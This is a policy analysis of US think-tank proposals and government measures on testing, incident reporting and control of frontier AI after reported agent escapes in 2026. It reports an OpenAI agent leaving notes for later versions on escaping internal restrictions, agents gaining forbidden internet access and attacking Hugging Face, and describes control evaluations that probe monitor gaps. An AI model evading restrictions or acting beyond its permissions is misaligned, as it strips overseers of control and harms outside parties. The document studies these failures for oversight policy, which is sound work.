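Lack of money is the simplest obstacle to better testing. Britain's AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than CAISI and priority access to more than $2 billion worth of national computing power. Scanlon and Egan report that CNAS, the Institute for Progress and the America First Policy Institute, founded by former Trump officials, have recommended between $59 million and $100 million a year for CAISI. The lowest figure is nearly six times CAISI's present budget.

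Withers and colleagues want CAISI to study deception and covert communication by models, and whether safeguards still work when a model is misaligned. They also want agencies to build test environments that closely imitate real national security systems, as armed forces build practice networks for their hackers. In these environments, a model would have fewer clues that it was being tested, and researchers could learn more about whether military settings make models behave worse, a question few have studied.

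The most useful of their proposals is probably the control evaluation, in which people take the model's place. An agency gives testers the access the model would have, such as email accounts and code repositories, and tells them to do harm without getting caught. If the agency's monitors stop 46 of their 50 schemes, the agency knows of four gaps to close before it connects the real model. The model's ability to recognise tests doesn't affect the result, because the model isn't being tested.

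The method can find only what the testers think of. A team told to escape OpenAI's sandbox might well have found the package service the agents used, but 1,200 agents working for days could try far more routes than a few people.

An agency that buys from two developers can use one company's model to check the other's work. If a model made hidden errors in 100 of 10,000 intelligence summaries and a second model caught nine errors in ten, ten would get through. If the second model shared a fifth of the first one's blind spots, it would miss those 20 errors and eight of the other 80, so 28 would get through. Withers and colleagues therefore want the models to be independent as well as good. A second supplier also protects an agency if the first one's model proves faulty.

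Some faults may be easier to find in a model's training than in the finished model. Developers could use cryptography to prove claims about their training data and methods to an outside auditor. In the launcher example, an auditor might confirm, without receiving the training images, that they included launchers travelling alone. Withers and colleagues think the techniques exist, but that adapting them to protect trade secrets and still give a buyer enough information will be harder.

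Their plan for surge hiring is meant to avoid recruiting too many specialists too early. The government would give security clearances to outside experts and keep them on standby through its existing contracts with AI companies. It could then bring them in quickly in a crisis, although some might be investigating their own employers.

### What companies would have to report

Scanlon and Egan want the reporting rule to cover models that companies use internally but haven't released. In early 2026 such models were about two months ahead of anything the public could use, and no government body oversaw them. Scanlon and Egan also want to extend Executive Order 14409, which contains the administration's framework for AI oversight, to the most powerful internal models.

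A company has less reason to reveal an incident that harms nobody outside it. Scanlon and Egan cite a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent left notes on the company's systems, apparently for later versions of itself, about how to escape internal restrictions. An OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had been "happening for a while".

The value of a reporting rule depends on what triggers it. If it covered only harm to outsiders, OpenAI would have had nothing to report until it noticed the break-in on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. A rule that covered near misses would have required a report in May, when OpenAI staff found the message board and the forbidden internet access. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury, so the attack would not have qualified on that ground.

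There would be many reports of near misses, and most would come to nothing. Aviation handles this with two systems. Airlines must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, while pilots can report near misses to NASA in confidence.

Scanlon and Egan would also require companies to describe their monitoring, since a company that doesn't monitor will have little to report. To remove legal reasons for silence, they want antitrust officials to confirm that AI companies may work together on alignment, and Congress to broaden a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats to cover misalignment. Egan and colleagues also call for whistleblower protection, and want AI companies to join the centre for sharing information about AI threats that the Action Plan proposed.

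### Why none of them asks for a pause

*Catalyzing Crisis*, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, *Off Target* and the July 2026 commentary propose neither a cap on the computing power used in training nor a pause. Digi24 and Novosti list neither measure among the recommendations of *Sovereign Agents*. Drexel and Withers warn officials against fixating on worst cases at the expense of a technology they call strategically indispensable. Egan and colleagues reject the 2023 call for a pause because of the discoveries it would have prevented. Withers and colleagues call the urgency of recent US policy appropriate.

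Scanlon and Egan come closer to proposing a limit. They want the government to bring companies together to stop capabilities from getting far ahead of alignment, but they don't say what should happen if a company gets ahead anyway. Outside CNAS, Fist and colleagues want governments to decide in advance at what point automated AI research becomes too dangerous, so that companies could move resources elsewhere.

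Gladstone AI had gone much further in *Defense in Depth* (2024), a plan that the State Department commissioned but did not endorse. Gladstone wanted Congress to ban training AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power. A new federal agency would set the limit, which might be just above what OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Companies would need the agency's permission to train and release models above a second, lower limit. Gladstone also wanted officials to consider making it a crime to publish the parameters of powerful models.

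CNAS's approach depends on the government noticing a danger and acting in time, whereas Gladstone's cap would apply before anyone had evidence about a particular model, so a model couldn't avoid it by behaving well only in tests. Inspectors would also find it easier to check the size of a data centre than how the software inside it would behave.

A cap on computing power would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones, and would weaken as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every eight months, then two years after the cap took effect, a company could stay within it and build a model that would have needed eight times the cap at the start. The agency would have to keep lowering the cap, against the wishes of companies that had built their businesses around it.

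Gregory Allen of CSIS told TIME in 2024 that the government was very unlikely to adopt such a ban without an outside shock. The escapes of summer 2026 were such a shock, but the White House responded with a voluntary agreement and a task force whose chairman rejects a pause. Either the shock was too small to bring about a ban, or Allen underestimated the resistance to one.

### What Congress and the White House did

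The firmest measures are in the defence act, and Withers and colleagues describe four of its sections.

| Section | What it provides for |
|---|---|
| 224 | National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institutes, which could build realistic test environments |
| 1533 | Standard Pentagon methods for assessing AI models |
| 1535 | A senior Pentagon committee to plan policy for advanced AI |
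| 6603 | Testing standards and facilities that intelligence agencies will use before they buy AI, including commercial models for classified networks |

These provisions require testing, but they don't guarantee that the tests will look for misalignment. The methods under section 1533 could measure only accuracy, in which case the launcher model would pass with 98% accuracy. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models also leaves little time for a control evaluation.

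The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended research into the interpretability, control and robustness of AI. Withers and colleagues cite that recommendation in asking the National Science Foundation and the research agencies of the Pentagon and the intelligence services to fund work that companies neglect. Egan and colleagues call the plan a solid blueprint but say its measures still need legal authority, detailed rules and funding.

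Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed stricter rules in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of the largest models would have to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme resembles the compulsory testing that Egan and colleagues want officials to plan for in case voluntary arrangements fail, but it would be in a different department from CAISI.

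In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, leading AI companies agreed to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions of safety standards, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. Withers and colleagues also want outside evaluators, because developers have a conflict of interest. They want agencies to use their purchases to support several evaluators, since one may catch what another misses. The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore an auditor's findings without breaking any law.

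Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its charter leaves industry mainly responsible for managing AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Force will examine how companies tell the government about hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. It has 120 days, which the White House can extend.

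The Force brings together the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the intelligence agencies, which is part of what Egan and colleagues wanted from a permanent working group on AI and national security. But they wanted the White House science office and the National Security Council to lead the group, with CAISI in charge of AI risks across the government. The intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating models, according to Outlook India. CAISI could therefore lose influence even if the government does more testing.

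Clayton compared his task to the early days of aviation, when the government promoted flying and safety together, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Egan and colleagues use the same example, but they include the federal safety rules that airlines had to obey. The Force's charter offers no comparable rules.

The administration's most forceful act of the year, an export-control order against Anthropic, used a power it already had. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Csernatoni and Pawlak see it as proof that a government can abruptly change who has access to a powerful model, whatever its developer has decided. A similar order could withdraw a misbehaving model, provided it ran only on its developer's computers.

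### Whether the reports caused any of this

In several cases, officials and legislators acted before the analysts published, so the government was not simply adopting their proposals. The defence act became law in December 2025, three months before *Off Target*, which Withers and colleagues wrote partly to help agencies carry out the act. The Action Plan came four months before *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced his AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, a month before Scanlon and Egan praised it. When Drexel and Withers recommended more testing of large models in 2024, the Biden administration had already set up the AI Safety Institute to do it.

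Government policy also influences what analysts propose. Analysts who want officials to act tend to present their ideas as the next step in a policy the officials already have. Drexel and Withers built on Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and *Off Target* presents its research funding as consistent with Trump's plan. This makes a proposal easier to accept, but if policy later matches the proposal, that is poor evidence that the analysts caused the policy. It also ties the proposal to one president, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

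The summer's escapes, and Amodei and Altman's promises to admit outside evaluators, both came before the accord and the Force and could also explain them. The administration might have done much the same without the think tanks' reports.

CNAS says it doesn't lobby, but its staff answer the government's requests for advice. Hayum and his colleagues (2026) did so in March, when CAISI asked how to secure AI agents. Their influence would be easier to see if CAISI adopted a measure that only they had suggested.

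Another test of the analysts' influence is what happened to the proposals the government was least likely to think of by itself. The clearest cases are limits on open-weight models and new liability for releasing sovereign agents, and the administration has taken the opposite view on both. The analysts seem to have had most success where officials already agreed with them. They may still have affected details or helped officials defend measures in private, which would leave little public trace.

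### What awaits the new Congress

Bills that the present Congress hasn't passed will lapse when a new one convenes on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Testing has support in both parties. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration for safety standards and stricter tests, including tests of whether models can evade their sandboxes (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Before July, few senators would have had a reason to ask about sandbox evasion.

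Liability is more contested. Clayton says consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harm from AI. That is plausible when a company sells a customer a faulty agent, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a model that OpenAI hadn't sold to anyone, and Hugging Face wasn't a buyer. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson 2026) finds no clear answer in existing law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes intentional intrusion, but OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing. Hugging Face could still argue in a civil suit that OpenAI was negligent, for example by letting the tests continue after the June alert.

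Besides liability for those who release sovereign agents, Hayum wants laws to strengthen identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems, according to Digi24. An agent that had to prove its identity before renting a computer or opening an account would find it harder to fund itself. Unlike liability, these measures would work even if nobody could identify the agent's owner.

Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require a means of shutting agents down. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* (O'Grady, 2026) compares the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device to which the US government would have held spare keys. O'Grady argues that a compulsory switch would endanger critical infrastructure, and there is a real risk that a hostile state would find and use the switch. The objection is much weaker if only the operator can use it. Neither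 version would stop an escaped agent that ran its own copy of an open-weight model with the switch removed.

At the beginning of December, Nick Leiserson, who leads IST's cybersecurity centre, told two House Oversight subcommittees that the country needs congressional leadership more than at any time in his career (Leiserson, 2026, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*). He spoke about cyberattacks that use AI, which is mostly a misuse problem. That week, a panel on catastrophic risk at a Washington conference on the next Congress discussed artificial superintelligence as well as cyberattacks (Keith, 2026, *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*). The speakers, who included representatives of OpenAI and Comcast, urged AI developers to cooperate more closely with companies that run critical infrastructure.

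The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days end around the start of February, four weeks after the new Congress convenes. Its charter directs it to work within existing authorities, so it is unlikely to ask for compulsory reporting or testing. Members of Congress who want either will probably have to write the bills without its help.
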